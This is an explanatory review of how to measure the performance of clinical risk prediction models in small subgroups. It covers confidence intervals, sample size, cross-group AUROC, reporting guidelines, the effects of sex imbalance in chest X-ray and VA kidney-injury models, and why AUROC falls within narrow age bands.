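In the example, men and women have the same AUROC, and a test shows no significant difference. But the difference has a standard error of 0.063, so its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.12. The data are therefore consistent with a model that ranks women just as well as men or one that is much worse for women.

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women. With samples of this size, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in only about three studies out of ten. Readers of the other seven might conclude that the model works equally well for both sexes.

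In the intensive care data, Roller and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for men and 0.88 for women, and a bootstrap test showed no significant difference. Their main text gives no confidence interval for the difference, so readers can't tell from it how large a gap the data could rule out.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. To rule out a gap of more than 0.05 in the example, the study would need about 1,840 women, 184 of them with the outcome, even if the observed AUROCs were identical. In very large samples, a gap too small to affect anyone's care can still be statistically significant.

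### How many patients a subgroup needs

A common rule of thumb is that a validation sample should have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, a plot of observed against predicted risk. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how spread out its predictions are. They choose a target width for each confidence interval and calculate the sample size from that. For the AUROC, they recommend a width of at most 0.1. With an AUROC of 0.80 and a base rate of 10%, this requires about 840 patients by their formula and about 1,140 by the Hanley-McNeil formula.

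Estimating calibration can require more patients than estimating the AUROC. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, Riley and colleagues calculated that 347 patients were enough to estimate the AUROC and 423 were enough for the ratio of observed to expected cases. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, required 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome. They also simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 cases. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. A calibration curve for a subgroup of that size could make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated or hide a real error.

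These calculations are for whole validation studies, but the arithmetic is the same for a subgroup. If women are 6% of patients and 10% of them have the outcome, a study needs nearly 17,000 patients to include 100 women with the outcome. Researchers can instead deliberately include a larger share of women than the population has. The results within each sex do not depend on the share of women in the sample, but researchers have to weight the sexes back to their real proportions before calculating any overall figure.

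Some studies set minimum requirements for relying on a subgroup's result. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (Pandey, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 4.3 million veterans and labelled an estimate unreliable if the group had fewer than 20 patients with the outcome or fewer than 20 without it, or if its bootstrap interval was wider than 0.12. The 200 women in the example would just meet the minimum counts, but their AUROC interval is 0.24 wide, so their estimate would still be labelled unreliable.

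The limit on interval width is less strict for measures with small values. Pandey and colleagues compared age groups by the area under the precision-recall curve. One of their models, which predicted homelessness within nine months, scored 8.9% for veterans aged 18 to 29 and 1.8% for those aged 80 to 100. The interval for the oldest group ran from 0.6% to 6.1%, which is well within the limit even though the upper end is about ten times the lower. It is also unclear how much of the gap between the two groups reflects different base rates of homelessness.

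All of these intervals describe uncertainty from the validation sample only. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose adding the uncertainty that comes from the training cohort:

total variance = variance from the model + variance from the validation sample

Uncertainty about a model's performance in a small subgroup comes partly from the model and partly from the validation sample. Researchers can estimate the model's share by drawing many versions of the model that are compatible with the training data and evaluating each one on the validation sample. In one case study, the model accounted for 12% of the total uncertainty in the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes) and 78% in the calibration slope. These shares help researchers decide what data to collect next. For example, if most of the uncertainty about women comes from the validation sample, testing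 the model on more women will reduce it, but if most comes from the model, researchers need to refit it with more women in the training cohort.

### Ranking patients across groups

An AUROC calculated within each group can be perfect while the model ranks patients from different groups wrongly. Suppose that a model gives these predicted risks to four patients:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it |
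|---|---|---|
| Man | 30% | 12% |
| Woman | 10% | 4% |

Suppose a model scores two men and two women, and one patient of each sex has the outcome. Within each sex, the patient with the outcome has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1 for both men and women. But the woman with the outcome has a lower score than the man without it, and at a treatment threshold of 11%, doctors would treat him and not her. Halving every woman's predicted risk would produce this kind of error.

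Earlier researchers proposed the cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome from one group scores higher than a random patient without it from another. In the example, it is 0 for women with the outcome against men without it, and 1 for men with the outcome against women without it. With k groups there are k² values, including each group's ordinary AUROC, so five age bands give 25.

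*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one value per group, the group-level AUROC. This is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, among all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without in which at least one belongs to the group. For the four patients above, three pairs include a woman and the model ranks two of them correctly, so the women's value is 0.67. The paper defines a group-level version of the concordance index in the same way. That index is the equivalent of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, and measures how often the patient who has the event sooner has the higher predicted risk.

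They tested both measures on PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The test data were the records of 166,088 Americans, of whom 1.8% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event:

| Group | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
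| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group values are similar across racial groups, while the group-level values differ more. Asian patients have the lowest group-level AUROC of the three racial groups but the highest group-level concordance, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why in the main text. The results show that ranking patients across groups differs from ranking them within groups, but they do not establish which patients PREVENT works less well for. Wang and colleagues also report no results by sex or age, and these measures cannot show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, for instance in young adults.

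The group-level AUROC has two further drawbacks for comparing men and women. First, cross-group pairs, made up of one man and one woman, count towards both sexes' values, so a low value doesn't show which sex the model ranks too low, whereas the xAUC does. Second, almost all the pairs counted for a small group are cross-group pairs. In the sample of 200 women and 3,000 men, 111,600 pairs include a woman, but only 3,600 (3%) are between two women. If the model could no longer rank women among themselves but ranked them against men as well as before, their group-level AUROC would fall by only about 0.01. The cross-group pairs also depend on the same 20 women with the outcome, and Wang and colleagues warn that estimates for small groups are highly uncertain even when the whole sample is large.

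A low cross-group AUC (xAUC) does not always mean that the model is wrong. Suppose that 40-year-olds have a stroke risk of 1% and 70-year-olds a risk of 15%, and the model predicts exactly these risks. Every 40-year-old who has a stroke then ranks below every 70-year-old who does not, so the xAUC for that comparison is 0. Researchers have to check calibration in each group to distinguish this case from a real error.

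### Searching for groups that nobody named

A list of groups drawn up in advance cannot include a group that nobody thought of. The algorithm that Neher and Wolfson used on the heart attack trial, which they call an unfairness tree, searches for such groups by repeatedly splitting the patients in two. At each step it works as follows:

1. It orders the patients by one characteristic, such as age. At each age it compares the share of all deaths that occurred up to that age with the share of all predicted deaths up to that age, and records the largest gap. If patients under 50 had 10% of the deaths but only 6% of the predicted deaths, the gap at 50 would be 4 percentage points.
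2. It shuffles the outcomes and predictions among patients 500 times, keeping each patient's outcome and prediction together, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large.
3. It repeats this for every characteristic and chooses the one with the strongest evidence of a mismatch, after correcting for the number of characteristics tested.
4. It splits the patients at the value that separates them most clearly and starts again within each half. It stops when no characteristic passes the test or the tree is five levels deep.

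The search compares shares, so it detects only errors that are uneven across patients. A model that predicted half the true risk for everyone would show no gap, so the overall ratio of observed to expected cases still needs a separate check.

In Neher and Wolfson's simulations with 1,000 patients, the algorithm made a split in 4.8% of datasets when there were no uneven errors, close to the intended 5%. It made a split in 94% when they added an error large enough to turn a 10% risk into a prediction of up to about 15%. With a smaller error, which raised 10% to at most about 11%, it identified the characteristics responsible in only 6%. Each characteristic that defined the affected patients was present in about half of the simulated population, so these figures do not show how well the algorithm would find an error confined to 5% of patients.

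For the heart attack data, Neher and Wolfson fitted the six models to 20% of the 30,510 patients, searched for subgroups in another 60% and checked the findings in the rest. The large groups they gave as examples were not defined by age or sex, so comparing only men with women would have missed them. One of the 17-predictor models underestimated risk in 5,013 patients from outside the United States who had a long time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 American patients, mostly with less severe heart failure.

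Many of the patterns also appeared in the held-out patients, especially when the researchers ignored groups of fewer than 50. Even 50 is small, since a group that size with a 10% risk of death would have about five deaths. A search also selects groups because their gaps are large, so part of each gap is probably due to chance. Neher and Wolfson therefore describe the estimates as exploratory. Groups found this way are candidates for the list in the next study, where researchers can measure them in new patients.

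### What guidelines and the law require

TRIPOD+AI is the current guideline for reporting prediction studies, with 27 main items. Under item 23a, authors should report performance "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list this among the notable changes from the 2015 version. Other items cover why results may differ between groups. Authors should describe known health inequalities, say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups, and report differences between groups in the data. They should also justify the sample size, but the item does not mention the size of each subgroup. The guideline does not set a performance standard that a model has to meet, so a study can follow it fully and describe a model that performs badly in women.

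PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) say they built fairness into the whole tool, but none of its 34 questions mentions age, sex or subgroups. Instead, assessors decide whether the patients are representative and whether the researchers measured predictors and outcomes in a similar way for everyone. They also decide whether the sample size was reasonable, and could reasonably answer yes for a study with 3,000 men and 200 women. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in the performance estimate, from imprecision, a wide interval that results from a small sample. The estimates for the 200 women could be free of bias and still too imprecise to use.

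Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as Roller and colleagues summarise it, requires the instructions for use of high-risk AI systems to include information on performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate". Their summary gives no list of groups or minimum sample size. They suggest that medical models should come with a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that gives results by subgroup, describes the training cohort and warns doctors about groups with few patients in that cohort.

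Studies do not always follow the guidelines. The review *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* checked nine studies against TRIPOD+AI. All nine fully reported which patients were eligible, but only one fully described how it had addressed fairness, and six did not mention fairness. Those studies used language models to extract information from breast cancer pathology reports, so they are only limited evidence of how often studies of risk models report subgroup results. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that would allow the same comparison across many fields.

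Age may receive less attention than sex. *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning*, a review of research on older people's healthcare, found that work on bias had concentrated on gender and race and often neglected age. Subgroup reporting also varies between recent studies of very large datasets. In their main text, Pandey and colleagues compare performance by race, age and ethnicity but not by sex, while Wang and colleagues published no separate result for the 91,896 women in their test data.

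## Women in mostly male training data

Researchers have studied mostly male training data in two ways. Some build several training cohorts from the same collection of records, vary only the share of women, and compare the resulting models. Others take a model trained on a mostly male population, such as US veterans, and test it on women in that population and elsewhere. The first method isolates the effect of the share of women, but its cohorts are artificial. The second comes closer to testing the predictions women would receive in practice, but the women in these populations may differ from the men in many ways besides their number.

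### The 2020 chest X-ray experiment

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) used two public collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and 43.5% of the images are of women. The other, CheXpert, has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, about 40% of them women. In both, software labelled the images with the diseases it found in the radiologists' reports.

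The researchers trained neural networks, which learn from the images themselves which patterns to use, to recognise chest diseases (14 of them in the NIH collection). They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew random sets of men's and women's images with the same number of cases of each disease, so that base rates did not differ between the sexes.
2. They mixed these sets into training cohorts in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women, while keeping the total number of images the same.
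3. They trained a network on each cohort and calculated its AUROC separately for men and women.
4. They did this 20 times with different random splits of the data.

Networks trained only on men ranked women less accurately than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. This held for three network designs and both collections. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, its AUROC, averaged over all diseases, was significantly lower than with equal numbers of men and women.

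Balanced training did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The total number of images was fixed, so the balanced cohort had half as many images of women as the all-women cohort, and the men's images evidently made up for most of the loss. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that diversity helps a network generalise and that people who build medical datasets should prioritise it.

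The only evidence that balanced training is as good is a lack of significant differences. The 20 runs also used the same images, so they show how stable the result is within these collections but not how much it would vary among new patients.

The experiment also changed the number and the share of women together. The cohort with 25% women had half as many images of women as the balanced cohort and one and a half times as many images of men. The experiment therefore can't show whether the additional men did harm or there were too few women. The distinction matters for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where women are a small share of a very large number of patients.

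### Gaps that remain with equal numbers

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the same two collections with stricter sampling. Some patients have a single image and others more than a hundred, so a few people can dominate both training and testing. The study used one image per patient and, where possible, chose one that showed disease. The researchers trained networks on cohorts with 0, 50 and 100% women, using ten splits of each collection, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

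In most combinations of disease and image collection, networks did not always perform better for the sex with more training images, so group imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps. For pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in the NIH images, networks trained only on women still ranked men more accurately. In CheXpert, the pattern for this disease was reversed, with better results for women.

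Weng and colleagues' results are compatible with the 2020 experiment because they compared women with men, while the experiment mainly compared women's results under different training cohorts. Suppose a network trained only on men has an AUROC of 0.86 for men and 0.78 for women, and one trained only on women has 0.84 for men and 0.82 for women. Training on women instead of men would raise women's AUROC by 0.04, but it would still be lower than men's.

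One proposed reason for the gap is anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that breast tissue casts a shadow on a chest X-ray, which can hide a lung abnormality or cause confusion, even for radiologists. Women's images would then be noisier in Chen and colleagues' sense, and adding more of them to the training cohort would not close the gap. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removes the breasts. The AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The test is imperfect because cropping also removes part of the lungs. However, anatomy would not explain why the gap for pneumothorax reverses from one collection to the other.

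Weng and colleagues trained networks to recognise pneumothorax on equal numbers of men and women from one of two image collections, then tested them on both collections. A large gap between the sexes appeared only on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained the networks on, which suggests that the gap depended on the test data.

Label errors are one possible reason. When a patient had an image that showed disease, choosing it instead of a random one raised the AUROC considerably in both collections, especially in the NIH data. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that many images labelled as normal are not. For example, the software may record "no finding" when a radiologist reports no change since the previous image, even if that image showed disease. They could not establish whether such errors are more common for one sex.

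Medical devices in the images can also distort the results. Doctors may treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both collections networks were more likely to rule out pneumothorax in patients without a drain. They did worse on patients with pneumothorax but no drain, and on those with a drain but no pneumothorax. The networks had partly learned to recognise the treatment. If drains were more common among men with pneumothorax than among women with it, the networks could have a higher AUROC for men however many women were in the training cohort.

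In experiments with skin images, training on equal numbers of men and women did not guarantee equal results. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) varied the share of women from 0 to 100%. A standard network did better for men when the training cohort was 75%, 95% or 100% male, and the gap was substantial at 95% and 100%. It did better for women when the cohort was entirely female. In mixed cohorts, the study's models tended to favour men whatever the share of women. An earlier study with a similar design, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024), found that the gap was less apparent in mixed cohorts than after training only on men.

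The type of model may matter too. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) compared logistic regression with a neural network across training cohorts with different sex ratios. The two performed similarly overall, but the neural network's accuracy and AUROC differed significantly between men and women.

### Comparing whole collections

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the sexes without changing the make-up of the training data. They trained the same type of network separately on three collections: CheXpert, the NIH images and PadChest, which comes from a Spanish hospital. Each network learned to recognise five abnormalities and the absence of any finding, with a threshold for each of these six labels that was the same for men and women. These are the averages over the six labels:

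| | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the data | 34.4% | 45.4% | 52.9% |
| AUROC, women | 0.798 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| AUROC, men | 0.853 | 0.933 | 0.958 |
| False negative rate, women | 22% | 19% | 21% |
| False negative rate, men | 25% | 11% | 25% |
| False positive rate, women | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate, men | 20% | 22% | 21% |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that results were consistently better for the age and sex groups with the most data. Their figures for sex only partly support this. The AUROC gap between men and women is largest in CheXpert, which has the smallest share of women. But PadChest has more women than men, and its gap of 0.045 is larger than the NIH gap of 0.032.

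These gaps are also uncertain. The table has no confidence intervals, and the PadChest data included only 48 images with pneumothorax. A tenth of the data was kept for testing, so a sixth of the average depends on about five of those images. The labels are also a problem. When two radiologists reviewed 120 CheXpert images, each agreed with only about half of the labels. For pneumothorax, one agreed with 4 of 20 labels and the other with 8.

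Models with a lower AUROC for women did not always miss disease more often in women than in men. In CheXpert and PadChest, the false negative rate was lower for women than for men, but the false positive rate was much higher. In the NIH data, both rates were higher for women.

Using the same threshold for both sexes can by itself produce differences in sensitivity and false positive rate if a model gives women slightly higher scores than men in the same condition. The AUROCs within each sex do not reveal this error. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate between groups in 133 models for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, and traced differences by race and sex to the shared threshold. Changing the share of women in the training cohort would not necessarily correct this error.

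### A kidney model trained on veterans

Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, but by then the damage is often hard to reverse. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, the model was trained on the records of 703,782 VA patients and reached an AUROC of 0.921. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis.

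Only 6.38% of the patients were women. The model missed 55.2% of episodes in women and 44.0% in men. This difference does not by itself show that the model worked less well for women. If women have a lower risk, a smaller share of them will be above a given threshold, even if every prediction is correct.

DeepMind did not release its acute kidney injury model, so a University of Michigan team led by Jie Cao built its own version and published the work in 2022. Doubts about the mostly male training cohort prompted the work, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. The full results are in Cao's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*.

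Cao's team used one admission for each of 278,813 veterans, 94% of them men, who were admitted to 118 VA hospitals over one year. The team also had data on 165,359 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital system between 2016 and 2020, about half of them for women. The VA's computing platform lacked the hardware to efficiently train a neural network like DeepMind's main model, so the team rebuilt one of DeepMind's alternative models, which used boosted trees.

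Every six hours, for up to seven days, the model estimates a patient's risk over the next 48 hours. It has 1,467 predictors, among them age, sex, earlier illnesses, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. Because sex is a predictor, the trees could in principle learn different patterns for women. The outcome has five categories:

- no kidney injury
- stage 1, a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to one and a half times the patient's usual level
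- stage 2, a rise to two to three times the usual level
- stage 3, a rise to more than three times the usual level, or to 4.0 mg/dL or more
- kidney injury that requires dialysis

For any kidney injury, Cao's version of the model had an AUROC of 0.820 among veterans, lower than the 0.889 that DeepMind reported for its own boosted trees. Cao's version used fewer than half as many predictors and left out billing codes, which were important in DeepMind's model, so its results by sex may differ from those of DeepMind's model.

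The gap between the sexes was largest for stage 3 or worse, where the AUROC was 0.711 for women and 0.839 for men. For dialysis, the most severe category, the AUROC was 0.893 for women and 0.954 for men. The gap was smaller for any injury (0.794 for women and 0.819 for men) and for stage 2 or worse (0.764 and 0.775).

Calibration also differed, with the model overestimating women's risk of any kidney injury. Cao suggests that this could fit DeepMind's finding that the original model missed more episodes in women, but a model that overestimates women's risk should flag more of them and miss fewer. The difference in base rates is a more likely explanation. Among veterans who did not have kidney injury when they arrived, 6.0% of women and 10.7% of men developed it.

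Cao's team found no comparable disadvantage for Black patients, who were about 20% of the veterans. For stage 3 or worse, the AUROC was 0.849 for Black patients and 0.819 for white patients. Cao suggests the reason may be that Black patients made up a larger share of the training cohort than women did. This explanation fits the X-ray experiments, but Black and white patients may also differ less than men and women in how kidney injury develops or how doctors record it.

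### Adding ten trees

Only 94 women in the whole VA cohort reached stage 3 or worse, so the training cohort, 64% of the total, had about 60. Cao's team reasoned that if this shortage caused the gap, data from a hospital with as many women as men should correct it. They used 33,077 Michigan admissions, a fifth of the total, for further training. If severe cases were spread evenly across the Michigan admissions, these included about 240 admissions of women with stage 3 or worse, which would raise the number of severe cases among women in the training data about fivefold.

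Boosted trees make this simple, because each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. The VA model had 160 trees for each of the five outcome categories. The researchers kept all of them and added trees fitted to the Michigan data:

new score = score from the first 160 trees + η × (sum of the new trees' outputs)

Here η is the learning rate, which limits how much each tree can change the score, and it was 0.1 in the VA model. The model then converts its five scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training stopped after ten trees, when further trees hardly reduced the log loss on another fifth of the Michigan admissions. The extended model therefore has 170 trees for each category. Ten trees can change many predictions because every patient passes through all of them.

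For stage 3 or worse, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Tested on | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 160 trees | Veterans | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.13 |
| Original, 160 trees | Michigan patients | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.06 |
| Extended, 170 trees | Michigan patients | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.03 |
| Extended, 170 trees | Veterans | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.14 |

In Michigan, the extension improved the results for both sexes and halved the gap between them, but the women's 95% interval (0.846 to 0.865) was still entirely below the men's (0.879 to 0.893).

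Much of the improvement had little to do with sex. In Michigan, the original model's AUROC for stage 2 or worse was only 0.65 for women and 0.66 for men. Adding ten trees raised these by almost the same amount, to 0.81 and 0.82. The Michigan patients were on average 12 years younger than the veterans, and the original model had generally overestimated their risk at all stages. Michigan also had no data on central venous pressure, which the model used as a predictor. The new trees could adjust for these differences between the hospitals whether or not the added patients were women.

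Stage 3 or worse was the only outcome for which the AUROC rose clearly more in women (by 0.09) than in men (by 0.06). For dialysis, the extension lowered the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.940 in women and from 0.955 to 0.930 in men. Comparing these results with those of the original model extended with Michigan men alone could separate the effect of including more women from the effect of using local data.

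### Why the gap persisted among veterans

When Cao's team tested the extended model on veterans, the gap was as large as before. Cao concludes that the small number of women in the training cohort does not fully explain the gap. If it did, adding women to the training data should have improved the predictions for women veterans too.

That argument holds only if women from Michigan can stand in for women veterans. The ten new trees reflect how laboratory results, medicines and earlier illnesses relate to kidney injury in one Michigan hospital system, and those relationships may differ in the VA. Larrazabal and colleagues added women from the same collection as the women in the test, whereas the Michigan extension both added women and changed the hospital. The extension therefore gives some evidence against a general shortage of data on women, but it does not rule out a shortage of data on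 women veterans.

The gap is also uncertain because the test set had only 3,119 women. If severe cases were spread evenly across the cohort, about 20 of these women reached stage 3 or worse. The model makes a new prediction every six hours, and each one covers the next 48 hours, so the same woman can count several times. The analysis therefore had 88 positive predictions for women.

Cao calculated the interval for the original model's AUROC in women veterans, 0.652 to 0.770, as if those 88 predictions were independent. If each woman is counted only once, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of about 0.58 to 0.84, which reaches the men's 0.839. The true uncertainty lies between the two. The fall in AUROC from 0.711 to 0.691 is far too small to show that the extension made predictions worse for women veterans, although Cao says the gap widened. Cao acknowledges that the low number of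 events may have affected the results.

However, chance probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The original model also did worse for women in the Michigan test set, which had roughly 700 admissions of women with stage 3 or worse. The gap there was half as large but estimated much more precisely.

### Matching the women

Women veterans and women at Michigan differ in age, race and health. To find out whether this explained the extended model's poor results, Cao's team selected Michigan women who resembled women veterans. Security rules prevented the researchers from putting the two datasets together, so they couldn't pair individual patients. Instead they sampled Michigan women from the test set, with some women appearing more than once, until the group's averages on four characteristics were close to those of the women veterans:

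| | Women veterans | Michigan women | Matched Michigan women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 58.4 (14.6) | 55.2 (19.1) | 58.8 (18.4) |
| White | 58.8% | 81.4% | 58.2% |
| Severe chronic kidney disease | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Heart failure | 6.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| AUROC of the extended model, stage 3 or worse | 0.691 | 0.855 | 0.856 |

The AUROC for the matched women was almost the same as for the Michigan women overall, and much higher than for the women veterans. Cao therefore infers that differences in medical practice are a more likely explanation than differences between the patients.

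The matching supports only the conclusion that the averages of these four characteristics do not account for the difference. The matched women still vary more in age than the women veterans. The two groups may also differ in why they were admitted, how ill they were and which medicines they took, none of which the researchers matched.

Heart failure is a particular problem because the two datasets record it differently. The VA figures for earlier illnesses come from records in the year before admission, while the Michigan figures come from the current stay. This may explain part of the difference between 6.5% and 23.2%. The researchers chose few Michigan women with recorded heart failure, which may have made that group healthier than the women veterans.

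The comparison also favours Michigan, since the extended model had been trained on patients there. That local training, or an unmatched characteristic, could produce the same high AUROC. Testing the original model on the matched women would have removed the training advantage. The original model's AUROC for all Michigan women was 0.763, much closer to the 0.711 for women veterans.

Clinical practice could still matter because the stages depend on creatinine, which the records contain only when a doctor orders a test. If doctors undertested women veterans, the records would miss some of their injuries and the model would have older information about them. Cao's team did not compare how often doctors tested men and women. Differences between hospitals may also contribute. The original model's AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across the VA hospitals, although some of that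 range must be due to chance in the smaller ones.

A more direct way to test whether the shortage of women explains the model's worse performance on them would be to train it on more women veterans from the same health system. Cao's team used one year of admissions, with 15,759 women. DeepMind's cohort had about 45,000 women, and the VA has treated more than a million since 2000. If a model trained on several times as many women veterans still ranked women by risk much less accurately than men, a lack of data would be a poor explanation. The test set would also have to be larger.

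## Age groups with few patients

Researchers can split patients by age as they do by sex, but the results are harder to interpret. Most diseases become more common with age, so age is often one of the strongest predictors in a model. Within a narrow age band, the model loses much of the information it uses to rank patients. A single risk threshold can also flag almost everyone in an old group and almost no one in a young one. Both effects appear even when every predicted risk is exactly right, and adding young patients to the training cohort would not remove them.

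### Why ranking looks worse within an age band

Suppose a model uses age and blood pressure, and its predictions match the true risks exactly:

| Age | Blood pressure | Patients | Risk | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Normal | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 50 | Raised | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| 75 | Normal | 500 | 15% | 75 |
| 75 | Raised | 500 | 30% | 150 |

The AUROC is 0.77 across all 2,000 patients, but 0.59 among the 50-year-olds and 0.61 among the 75-year-olds. In the whole sample, almost half of the pairs used to compute the AUROC consist of a 75-year-old with the outcome and a 50-year-old without it, and the model ranks all of these pairs correctly. Within a single age there are no such pairs, and the model can separate patients only by blood pressure.

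Splitting patients by sex usually lowers the AUROC much less than splitting them by age. If men have a risk of 10% and women 13%, as in the earlier example, a model that uses only sex has an AUROC of 0.54 in a sample with equal numbers of each. In the table above, age alone gives 0.72.

The effect is large in real data too. In their 2016 paper on large validation datasets, Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of a coronary heart disease model across several studies. The AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age (how spread out the ages are). They also looked at QRISK2, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 general practices. It ranked patients less well in practices where the average age was higher and more patients smoked. Patients in those practices may have been more alike, or the predictors may have had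 different effects in a high-risk population.

The AUROC for one age band is not comparable with the overall AUROC, and the AUROCs for two bands are comparable only if their patients vary to a similar degree. For example, "under 65" can cover 47 years of adult life, while "80 and over" may cover little more than ten. Comparing two models on the same band is safer, as is checking calibration, because a sound model should be well calibrated in every band, however narrow.

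### Cardiovascular scores at the ends of the age range

Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, tested two established scores on three large datasets. CHARGE-AF estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, with separate equations by sex and race. In the largest dataset, Explorys, which combines American health records, the researchers could calculate CHARGE-AF for 4.75 million people and the Pooled Cohort Equations for 3.66 million. These are the results for the youngest and oldest bands:

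| Score | Age | Concordance index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF | 45–54 | 0.721 | 1.222 |
| CHARGE-AF | 85–90 | 0.566 | 0.422 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (white women) | 40–49 | 0.655 | 0.577 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (white women) | 70–79 | 0.580 | 0.474 |

Concordance fell steadily with age in all three datasets. Kartoun and colleagues point out that grouping patients by a strong predictor lowers discrimination. That explains why the values are low in general, but it does not by itself explain why they keep falling, since almost all the bands cover ten years. The researchers suggest that older people differ less from one another in risk, which would make them hard for even a perfect model to rank.

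The calibration slopes are stronger evidence of a real error. If a score gave each predictor the right weight, the slope would be close to 1 in every age band. A slope of 0.422 means that when CHARGE-AF predicts twice the rate of atrial fibrillation for one 87-year-old as for another, the true rate is only about a third higher. A low slope shows that the predictions are too spread out, but their average could still be right, so the slope alone does not support Kartoun and colleagues' interpretation that the scores tend to overestimate risk. Neither score accounts for deaths from other causes, which are most common in the oldest patients and may contribute to the problem.

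Chance cannot explain these results, because more than 800,000 of the Explorys patients with a CHARGE-AF score (17.4%) were 75 or older. The researchers tested the scores on these patients, but the results do not show whether older patients were rare in the cohorts used to develop the scores. The researchers did not try any remedy.

A score with good overall calibration can also be wrong at particular ages. Riley and colleagues describe a validation of QRISK2 and the older Framingham score in 1.1 million British women aged 35 to 74. Over the whole sample, QRISK2 predicted 1% more cardiovascular events than occurred and Framingham 3% more. But Framingham overestimated risk in women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it in those aged 70 to 74. These errors cancelled in the total, as the errors for men and women did in the invented pooled model. QRISK2 was accurate in all eight five-year age bands.

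Both scores were tested on the same women, so neither the age range nor the number of patients in each band made good calibration impossible. QRISK2 had the advantage of being trained on more than 1.5 million patients from general practices in the same country. The usual check, a chart of predicted against observed risk for the whole sample, showed only a slight overestimate at high risks for both scores. Framingham's error appeared only in a separate check by age.

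### Young adults and fixed thresholds

In the invented example with two ages, a treatment threshold of 10% would flag all the 75-year-olds and none of the 50-year-olds. The false negative rate would be 0% for the 75-year-olds and 100% for the 50-year-olds, although the model predicts everyone's risk exactly. Young adults are in a similar position when doctors use a threshold that suits older patients.

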